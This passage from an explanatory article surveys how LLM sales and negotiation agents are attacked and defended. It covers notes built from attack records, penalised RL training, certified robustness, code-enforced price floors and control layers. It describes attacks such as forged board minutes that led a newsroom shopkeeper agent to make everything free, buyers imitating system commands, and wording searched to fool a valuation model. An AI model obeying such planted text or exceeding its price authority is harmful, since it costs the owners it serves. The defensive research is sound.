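
If an agent fails a search-based test, its owner can change its instructions or train the model. Changing the instructions takes less work because the model's weights stay the same.

### Rules written from attack records

After their profit searches, Wang and colleagues turned the attack records into advice for the targets. For each target, they selected the most damaging games. In the auction, these were games where the opponent's surplus was at least 25, and in the other three kinds of game, they were those that left the target worse off than no deal would have. The target model read these records and summarised its recurring mistakes in a short list of notes, which the researchers placed before its original prompt. A note for the desk agent might tell it to ignore a buyer's account of the marketplace's rules.

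The targets then faced the same optimised opponents again. The table gives their average surplus in the ultimatum game.

| Target | Without the notes | With the notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.10 | 9.30 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.40 | 5.70 |

All six targets went from a loss to a gain. An even split would have given each player 20, so the opponents still did better than the targets in these games. Qwen3-32B's confidence interval has zero width, which suggests that every game ended with the same split, 35 points for the target and 65 for the opponent. In the sale and the shared project, the targets' average surplus also became positive. In the auction, the opponent's surplus no longer reached 25 in any game.

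This test favours the notes, because each opponent's prompt came from a search against the target without notes. An opponent that searches again can look for tactics the notes don't mention. Wang and colleagues write that targets with notes still did well against re-optimised opponents in most settings, but that a minority of cases needed further rounds of attack and repair. They call this evidence preliminary and give no figures.

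They also didn't compare the notes with a plain instruction never to accept less than 30, which may have provided some of the same benefit without attack records. An opponent can still argue about what the notes mean.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for crossing the limit

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and software stopped it from selling below its cost. The reward for a deal is

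R = (B − P) / |B − C|,

where B is the buyer's budget, P the agreed price and C the seller's cost. The software limits R to the range from −1 to 1. A negotiation without a deal scores 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required message format, the negotiation ends with a score of −1.

Suppose the budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $35. A deal at $38 scores 12/15 = 0.8, and a deal at $50 scores 0. Under the formula alone, paying $51 would score about −0.07, barely worse than walking away. With the penalty, an offer of $51 scores −1, so going over budget by a dollar is as bad as going over by twenty. When the seller's cost exceeds the budget, every deal scores −1, so the buyer does best to walk away.

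A seller's agent with a $40 limit could learn from the reverse of this reward. The budgets also varied between products, so the model had to learn to stay within whatever budget its instructions gave.

Training took 60 rounds of 512 negotiations each, using 802 products. Offers above the budget almost disappeared within the first few rounds, but the buyer took longer to learn to bargain. At first it opened with offers so low that many negotiations failed, and then its deal rate recovered to about 90%.

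Liu and colleagues tested the buyer on 128 other products. They also gave the seller short instructions to beg, insult the buyer or refuse nearly every offer. The table shows the percentage of negotiations in which the buyer went over its budget and the percentage that ended in a deal.

| Seller | Budget broken, before training | Budget broken, after | Deals, before | Deals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
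| Ordinary | 10.35 | 0.10 | 73.44 | 91.99 |
| Begging | 7.81 | 0.20 | 59.38 | 76.56 |
| Insulting | 18.95 | 0.20 | 35.35 | 73.24 |
| Unyielding | 36.72 | 1.17 | 0.78 | 40.04 |

The untrained buyer broke its budget more than three times as often when the seller simply refused to yield, but no more often when the seller begged. After training, the unyielding seller still caused the most violations. If every negotiation with it had the same 1.17% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 100 negotiations would be 69%.

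Nobody optimised these sellers against the trained buyer, so the results show only that the buyer resists ordinary pressure and a few fixed personalities. The 0.10% figure comes from about one violation in a thousand negotiations, so the true rate could be several times higher.

GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, never broke its budget against any of the four sellers, although it had no special training for this task. The trained buyer's advantage was in price, with an average reward of 0.77 against the ordinary seller, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4. The article gives two different sets of rewards for GPT-5.4 against the insulting and unyielding sellers, but the trained buyer's rewards were higher than those in either set.

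### A reward that teaches the model to close

Reinforcement learning can also weaken a limit if a bad deal gets the same reward as a sensible refusal. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models, first to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1 and then by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. One part of the reward was based on the share of the surplus the model captured in a good deal. That part was zero both for a deal past the model's reservation price and for walking away.

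The researchers then tested the models in negotiations where no price could benefit both sides. As a seller against GPT-4.1, the 8-billion-parameter model made a bad deal in 4% of these cases before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, which it had not faced in training, the rate rose from 0.25% after imitation to 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The 14-billion-parameter seller stayed at or below 0.25% throughout.

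Bergemann and colleagues recommend an explicit penalty for crossing the reservation price, which Liu and colleagues used. The reward in *STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026), by contrast, favours replies that tend to lead to a deal within the buyer's target budget and penalises replies that tend to end in a walk-away. When the seller's lowest price is above that budget, walking away is correct, but this reward still discourages it.

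### Imitating a model that refuses

A model can also learn to refuse by copying one that already does. Sadab and colleagues collected 842 replies from two Grok models that had given away almost nothing in their tournament, using only games in which the models kept all $100. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reproduce these replies.

In 48 matched games, the small model gave away 94.8% of its money before training and 1.0% after. Before training, it gave everything away in 92% of the games, which lasted 2.4 turns on average. After training, it kept the full amount in 98% of the games and played all ten turns. Even the requester that Sadab and colleagues had trained to ask more effectively got 2.1% from the trained model, but 99.0% from the untrained one.

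The tests used only two requesters, both based on the same small Qwen3 model, and neither was optimised against the new holder. All the training examples came from games that ended without a gift. A desk agent trained this way might learn to refuse $45 as well as $38, so its examples should include good offers that the seller accepts.

### Ordinary sales training can remove refusals

Sadab and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive dialogues about subjects such as charity, health and finance. None of the dialogues encouraged the model to give money away, but the assistant was the persuader in every one, so the model saw almost no examples of declining a request.

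When the model played the holder, it lost 12.4% of its money before this training and 83.5% after. Its chance of giving something on the first turn rose from 14% to 71%, and its average first gift rose from $4.71 to $29.78.

The training hardly improved the model's ability to persuade. As a requester, the trained model obtained 19.8% of the holders' money on average. The original obtained about 18% in the games that the tournament's technical fault didn't end on the first turn. Its average across all games was 9.1% because the fault ended half of them.

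A company that trains a sales agent on transcripts of successful pitches could therefore get an agent that is easy to talk into discounts and refunds. Standard safety tests might miss this because they use harmful requests, and a request for a discount is harmless. To detect it, the company would have to give the agent something valuable to hold and count how often it refuses an opening request.

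Sadab and colleagues suspect that the lack of refusals in the training dialogues caused the damage, but they did not train a comparison model on similar dialogues that included some. They also ran the original model through an online service and the trained one as a compressed local copy, so training was not the only difference between them. Their result is a good reason to test a sales agent after training, but it doesn't prove that adding refusals to the dialogues would prevent the damage.

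### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training attacks a model during training and teaches it to give the right answer to the altered inputs. Retraining on word-replacement rules, as Ribeiro and colleagues did, is a simple version. Tamber and colleagues compared several others on models that score texts. In one version, the software edits a text x to produce x′ and adds a penalty if the edit raises the score s:

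penalty = max(0, s(x′) − s(x))².

For the desk agent, s could be the probability of accepting a $38 offer. An edit that raises this probability from 2% to 12% would add a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01, while an edit that lowers it would add nothing. Paraphrase training instead uses (s(x′) − s(x))², which penalises a change in either direction.

Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others. Paraphrase training added so little robustness that Tamber and colleagues left it out of their combined method. Training on word changes protected poorly against inserted text, which resembles context wrapping. The combined method could protect better than any single kind of training, sometimes including training aimed at the attack being tested. These models score texts and don't negotiate, but the results suggest that an agent trained only on reworded offers could still give in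 to pleas and false deadlines.

Other researchers have had more success with paraphrase training when the goal is consistency. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) applies it to guard models, which estimate whether a chatbot's response is safe. A language model writes paraphrases of a response, a judging model discards those that change the meaning, and the guard model is trained to give the rest similar scores. In *RoParQ* (2025), fine-tuning made small models about as consistent across paraphrased questions as larger ones, though even the larger ones gave inconsistent answers.

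According to *Hallucination-R1* (2026), most such training uses paraphrases from predefined methods that don't target a model's weak points. An opponent searching for an effective rewording looks for those weak points.

### What a certificate guarantees

Testing can't rule out every attack, so researchers have looked for proofs that no input in a defined set can change a model's decision. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) gives such proofs for small text classifiers. Each word has a fixed list of permitted substitutes, and the proof covers every combination. A 12-word offer with five substitutes per word has 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, versions, which is too many to test one by one.

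The method, called interval bound propagation, works with ranges instead. For each of the numbers that represent a word, the software finds the lowest and highest values among the word and its substitutes. It then uses these ranges to compute, for each step of the classifier's calculations, a range that contains all possible results.

Suppose the classifier refuses an offer when its final score is positive. If the computed range for that score is 0.2 to 1.1, the classifier refuses every permitted version of the offer. If the range is −0.1 to 1.1, the method gives no certificate, although the classifier might still refuse every version. The ranges can be too wide because the method ignores how quantities depend on each other. For example, if a lies between 0 and 1, a − a is always 0, but the method subtracts the range from itself and gets −1 to 1.

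*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) used the same approach. But according to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the excess width of the ranges grows exponentially with the depth of the network, and the ranges were already useless for BERT, a language model far smaller than those that now negotiate.

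The 2022 work used a different method, which certified 76.45% of film reviews from IMDB and 90.58% of reviews from Yelp. An earlier certification method, SAFER, gained some robustness by randomly replacing words, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 96% to 82%.

Certificates of this kind would cover only a small part of the buyer's search. They would cover replacing "desk" with "table" if that word is on the list, but not reordering the sentence, offering $45 with a $7 rebate or adding a plea. The ranges can't be computed for unrestricted paraphrases or for arguments, because no complete list of either exists. The proof also covers only a single decision by a classifier, not a whole conversation.

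*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) extends certification to language models, but only for random changes to prompts. The researchers found that such changes can systematically shift the average output of parts of the network, and that a short round of fine-tuning can remove this shift. Because the certificates cover only random changes, they don't rule out a rare wording that an opponent could find by searching.

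### What firmness costs

A firmer agent may lose good deals. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained closed 75.0% of negotiations, while GPT-5.4 as a buyer closed 91.4%. The trained buyer still earned a higher average reward (0.41 compared with 0.18) because it got better prices.

The larger seller trained by Bergemann and colleagues did worse, earning less after imitation even though it got better terms in the deals it closed. In negotiations with GPT-4.1 where a profitable deal was possible, its deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Its average share of the surplus in completed deals rose from 39.4% to at most 68%. Counting failed negotiations as zero, its average share fell from 0.973 × 39.4 ≈ 38% to at most 0.493 × 68 ≈ 34%.

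The same trade-off applies to the desk. Selling at $30 costs the owner $5, while missing a sale at $45 costs $10 if no other buyer appears. Training that makes the agent refuse more often benefits the owner only if it prevents more than two sales at $30 for every sale at $45 that it loses. That is more likely in a marketplace with many optimised opponents than in one with mostly ordinary buyers.

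A model trained to hold its position can also reject correct information. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B only to resist persuasion. In a separate test with misleading arguments, the share of false claims it adopted fell from 61% to 15%. But when its answer was wrong and another model offered the right one, it accepted the correction only 13.7% of the time, down from 61.5%. A test that contains only misleading arguments would miss this failure and score the model as improved.

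Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then trained the model on equal numbers of cases where it should resist and cases where it should accept. This balanced training improved both abilities. The model accepted 68.7% of the corrections and kept 80.4% of its correct answers when another model argued against them, compared with 54.5% for the original model. In the separate test of misleading arguments, it adopted 23% of the false claims, slightly more than after the one-sided training.

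In a smaller model with the same balanced training, the probabilities the model assigned to its original answer and to the proposed one predicted about 96% of its decisions to switch or stay. Deciding by these probabilities works for trivia, which a model may have learned in training. It is less useful for a claim that ten identical desks are for sale nearby, which the agent has to check.

An agent can be open to correction about the desk's size or condition and still refuse every argument for selling it at $38, because the price limit is not a factual question. None of these experiments trained a model to make this distinction. An owner who wants both behaviors could test the agent separately on true corrections and on persuasive offers below the limit.

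## Enforcing the limit outside the language model

An owner can also leave the model unchanged but prevent it from completing a sale below the price limit. The model still talks to buyers, but a separate program decides whether a sale goes through, and that program does not receive the buyer's arguments.

### From a message to a sale

For the desk, the process has four steps:

1. The model and the buyer exchange messages.
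2. When the model accepts an offer, a parser, which is software that turns text into separate fields, extracts the price.
3. Ordinary code computes how much the owner would keep.
4. The code completes the sale if that amount is at least $40, and blocks it otherwise.

The model's acceptance is now only a request. Suppose the model requests a sale at price m in wording w with probability q(m, w). The probability of a sale is then

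p(m, w) = q(m, w) × 1[m ≥ 40],

where the last factor is 1 if m is at least 40 and 0 otherwise. For a $30 offer, p is zero for every wording, so a buyer who makes a million tries has no better chance than one who makes a single try. Even a model that agrees to everything can't sell the desk for $30.

The parser could still misread a message, but with a single price the code can check the payment instead of the chat. A buyer may word a $30 offer so that the parser extracts 40, but they won't get the desk until they pay $40. Offering $40 with a $10 refund has the same payoff as offering $30, and it also fails if refunds have to pass through the same code.

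Wording can still affect the price above the limit. A buyer who would have paid $55 may talk the model down to $40, which costs the owner $15 without breaking the limit.

### Working designs

*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* applies this separation to brokers, who pay carriers to move loads and so want a low rate. In round t of T, a formula sets the broker's offer at

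a + (b − a) × (t/T)^(1/β),

where a is the minimum rate, b is the target rate from the company's pricing software, and β is 3 divided by the percentage gap between them. If a is $2,000 and b is $2,120, the gap is 6% and β is 0.5. Halfway through the talks, the broker has conceded a quarter of the gap and offers $2,030. If b is only $2,030, β is 2, and the broker has already conceded 71% of the gap. It therefore holds firm when there is a lot to gain and closes quickly when there is little. It accepts a carrier's rate if that is no higher than the offer it was about to make, and a separate maximum serves as a hard ceiling.

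The tests covered 115,125 simulated negotiations. One part of them compared the formula with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that set its own prices. The model closed 69.6% of its negotiations and the formula 64.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. In completed deals, the formula saved 69.0% of the range between the minimum and maximum rates, and the model saved 64.2%. If failed negotiations count as zero, both averaged between 44% and 45%, so the broker lost nothing overall by taking pricing away from the model. The simulated carriers bargained in ordinary ways, though, and nobody searched for wordings that would defeat the system, so the tests don't show its resistance to rewording, which follows from the design.

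*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test in which agents run an online business, uses the same separation for its simulated suppliers. Code determines every price and acceptance, a language model writes the chat around the exact figure, and a rule-based parser extracts the agent's offers from its messages.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, put a coded limit and a written one on opposite sides of the same table. Their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, has a simulated counterpart that accepts an offer with probability

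1[offer no worse than its reservation price] × σ(g),

where σ(g) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on factors such as time pressure. The first factor rules out a bad deal. A language model writes the counterpart's message only after the code has fixed the decision and the price.

To be valid, each reply from a tested model must contain a decision, a message and, if the decision is to make an offer, a price. An acceptance is valid only if there is an offer on the table, and it binds at that offer's price, whatever the message says. The software moves offers outside the public price range back into it, but it only records breaches of the model's own reservation price and doesn't block them. Critical violations include these breaches, invalid actions and prices outside the range. Seven of the thirteen models had none in 1,800 negotiations each, while Qwen3.6-Plus had the most, in 2.06% of its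 negotiations. Nobody optimised the counterpart's messages against these models, so a model's lack of violations is weaker evidence than the counterpart's, which is guaranteed by construction.

One of the benchmark's rules would be risky in a real market. If the software can't read a model's reply, it accepts the standing offer when that is at least as good as no deal, and otherwise proposes the model's reservation price. A buyer who could make the desk agent's replies unreadable could offer less than $35 and learn the owner's reservation price from the $35 counteroffer.

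### Fifty hostile buyers

In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested a broader check on a selling agent. A language model wrote 50 buyer profiles, ten for each of five types: buyers who invented crises to force the price down, asked for the seller's bank details, imitated system commands, pushed for a checkout without saying what they wanted, or stalled. The seller's minimum price was $90, and the buyer could pay up to $120.

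With GPT-5.4 as the seller, adding the control layer cut the share of negotiations with at least one unsafe action from 88% to 0% and raised the share that ended in a deal without violations from 12% to 96%. A separate run compared parts of the system, and its results are given as percentages of negotiations.

| Control | Violation carried out | Deal without violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 6 |
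| Policy reminder in the prompt | 98 | 2 |
| Price floor only | 42 | 50 |
| Reference monitor that only blocks | 0 | 62 |
| Control layer, blocking only | 0 | 60 |
| Control layer with repair | 0 | 94 |

Earlier tests had shown that training can make buyers keep to a written limit much more consistently, but the reminder in the prompt did not help here. With only the price floor in place, violations still occurred in 42% of the negotiations. The floor blocks low prices, so these violations presumably took other forms, such as unauthorised refunds or payments outside the platform.

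Blocking stopped the violations but also lost many deals. The full system instead corrects a proposal that breaks the limit, so if the model tries to offer $85, the software changes the figure to $90 and the talks continue. But a buyer who sees every low offer answered with $90 can infer that this is the seller's floor and refuse to pay more, which would leave the seller with none of the $30 surplus. Shi and colleagues did not test the system against such a buyer.

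They also warn that indirect phrasing may evade checks designed for explicit violations. This is a weakness of checks that have to recognise a phishing attempt in a message, but not of a check that compares a price with $90. For the checks with this weakness, 50 negotiations without a failure only rule out a failure rate above about 6%.

### Attacking the valuation

A single price needs little interpretation, but most commercial deals have more terms. Suppose the owner runs a furniture shop, and an offer for a desk covers the price, delivery date, warranty and rebate. The code computes

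u = price − rebate − delivery cost − expected warranty cost

and completes the sale only if u is at least 40. Delivery costs the shop $8 by Friday or $3 next week. A warranty against manufacturing defects costs $1 on average, and one that covers any damage costs $9.

A buyer offers $54 with a $5 rebate, delivery by Friday and a warranty clause in the buyer's own words. A language model classifies the warranty, and the code uses that classification to calculate u, the amount the shop gets. If the model classifies the clause as a defects warranty, u = 54 − 5 − 8 − 1 = $40, and the sale goes through. If the clause actually covers any damage, the shop gets only 54 − 5 − 8 − 9 = $32. The code always compares u with 40 correctly, but the misclassification makes u wrong. The buyer therefore searches for a clause that covers spills and scratches but that the model classifies as a defects warranty,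 using the same loop as the search over paraphrases, with acceptance as the feedback signal.

A buyer can also get past the limit by adding conditions to an offer. If the buyer asks for a $20 refund should the desk arrive after noon, the expected cost depends on how likely a late delivery is. If the model estimates a 5% chance when the true chance is 50%, the code subtracts $1 instead of $10.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a formal analysis of attacks on agents, includes a design in which a quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't issue commands. It pessimistically assumes that the attacker can choose that model's answer. On this assumption, the shop can count on only $32 from the buyer's offer. To guarantee $40, the code would have to require $62 for any desk with Friday delivery, a $5 rebate and a warranty worded by the buyer, even from buyers who want only the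 defects warranty.

A menu avoids this problem. The shop writes both warranties itself, the buyer ticks one, and the code looks up its cost. No model has to interpret the warranty, so the guarantee holds again, but buyers can no longer propose their own terms.

Valuation is difficult for models even when nobody is manipulating the text. GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, was one of the seven models without a critical violation in the main TERMS-Bench tests. In a commercial version of the benchmark, profit also depended on the resale value, the cost of fulfilling the order, overheads and the number of units. GPT-4o-mini lost money on 32.6% of its completed deals in that version, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost money on none. The freight system avoids this difficulty by negotiating only the rate. Pickup windows, waiting charges and payment terms are left for future work.

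### Concessions that the code doesn't count

A buyer can also ask for something the formula omits. If u has no term for assembly, a promise of free assembly leaves u unchanged, however long the job takes. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about what agents may do, has the same limitation. Its monitor can't enforce a rule that the policy omits, and it can correctly apply a rule to a wrong value from a compromised directory.

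Anthropic's office shop nearly made a concession of this kind. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both the shopkeeper and its manager agent were ready to agree. Their draft covered 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price was higher. At a January price of $1 a pound, the shop would have owed 400 × $0.35 = $140. The contract had no discount, so a check on discounts would have missed it. The agents dropped the plan when another employee told them that US law bans onion futures.

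The software also needs a rule for terms that an offer leaves out. In the bargaining experiments by Cosentino and colleagues, it filled in missing terms using an earlier offer. Suppose a buyer first asks for a desk with free delivery at $45 and later writes only "$41". If the code values the new offer without delivery but the buyer's receipt includes it, the shop has undercounted its costs. The shop can prevent this mismatch by generating the whole contract from the fields that the code valued and by making nothing in the chat binding.

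### Persuading whoever approves exceptions

An owner who worries about missing good deals may let somebody approve exceptions to the limit. The buyer can then try to persuade the approver instead.

Wall Street Journal reporters attacked the approver's authority in a version of the shop in their newsroom in late 2025, according to the newspaper's account, which To Vima republished. For a while, the shopkeeper rejected requests for lower prices. Then, instead of arguing about a price, a reporter supplied forged minutes in which a board suspended the manager agent's authority to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. The shopkeeper passed this on, the manager accepted it after some discussion, and everything became free.

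Anthropic notes that its shopkeeper and manager ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots. A second model is therefore a poor check on the first if both read the same persuasive text.

A human approver can check facts outside the conversation, but may tire or make mistakes, so a buyer can gain by triggering many approval requests. The owner can limit this by capping the number of requests per buyer and showing the approver the code's figures instead of the agent's summary. The sale also has to wait for the approver's answer. *Kairos* (2026), a monitor for agents, can hold an action until it decides, and it tells the agent if it refuses so that the agent doesn't carry on as if the action had happened. Otherwise, an agent selling a desk might tell the buyer that the desk is sold when the sale was refused.

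### What the buyer must be able to verify

A coded limit protects the owner even if nobody knows about it. To gain the bargaining advantage of Schelling's agent with fixed instructions, the owner must also convince the buyer that the limit is real. Computer security has a standard for such checks, which are known as reference monitors. *Causality Laundering* (2026) lists the three classical properties of a reference monitor as complete mediation, tamper-proofness and verifiability, which correspond closely to what the buyer needs to know.

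The buyer first needs evidence that the check exists. A marketplace could run the check for all sellers, publish the code and display the limit beside each desk. A buyer could also try to pay $39 and see whether the payment fails. One test is informative because the code is fixed, whereas one refusal from a language model is only weak evidence that it will refuse again.

The check must also cover every way to sell below the limit. A $40 floor at the checkout is not credible if the owner's agent can issue a $5 refund afterwards, list the desk again at $38 or arrange a private sale. The marketplace can control its own refunds and listings, but it can't stop the owner from selling to the buyer in person.

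Finally, nobody, not even the owner, should be able to change the limit during the talks. The owner's reservation price is $35, so the owner would rather sell at $38 than keep the desk. A buyer who knows or guesses this will wait for the owner to lower the limit, unless the marketplace has locked it until a stated date.

Publishing the check is safer than publishing the agent, because buyers gain nothing by practising against code that only compares a payment with the limit of 40. Code that values a deal with several terms is riskier to publish, because buyers can see which concessions it leaves out.

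### Stalemates and changed circumstances

A credible limit can also prevent a sale that both sides want. Suppose a buyer values the desk at $45 and has locked their own agent at a maximum of $38. Any price from $35 to $45 would leave neither side worse off, but no price satisfies both the seller's $40 floor and the buyer's $38 ceiling. Each side locked its limit to get a larger share of the $10 surplus, but neither gets any of it because the sale can't happen.

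The freight results show that inflexible rules can lose deals with stubborn opponents. The broker using the formula reached a deal with only 4.4% of scripted hardliners, who barely moved from their opening price, while the freely negotiating model reached one with 32.9%. The formula also never withdraws an offer, so when the pricing software cut the target below what the broker had already offered, the broker held at its last offer. Only 29.7% of those negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 65.1% overall.

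A check that can only allow or block has a further problem, described in *Kairos*. When the right answer depends on facts the check can't see, it must err towards either refusing legitimate work or releasing attacks. In another comparison by Shi and colleagues, a guard that could only allow or block proposals, with one retry, completed 60% of negotiations validly. The control layer, which could also repair proposals, completed all 50 validly.

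Circumstances can change after the owner sets the limit. In the earlier example, news of ten cheaper desks nearby meant that refusing $38 would cost the owner $1.60 on average. The owner could let the limit follow market data, much as the freight broker's target follows its pricing software. The buyer's messages would still have no effect on the limit. But if the data come from public listings, a buyer could lower the limit by posting ten fake desks at $36.

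The marketplace could avoid this manipulation by lowering the floor on a schedule that buyers can't influence, such as $1 a week. This would also end the stalemate between the $40 floor and the $38 ceiling. But a buyer who knows the schedule can get the desk for $38 by waiting two weeks, as long as nobody else buys it first.
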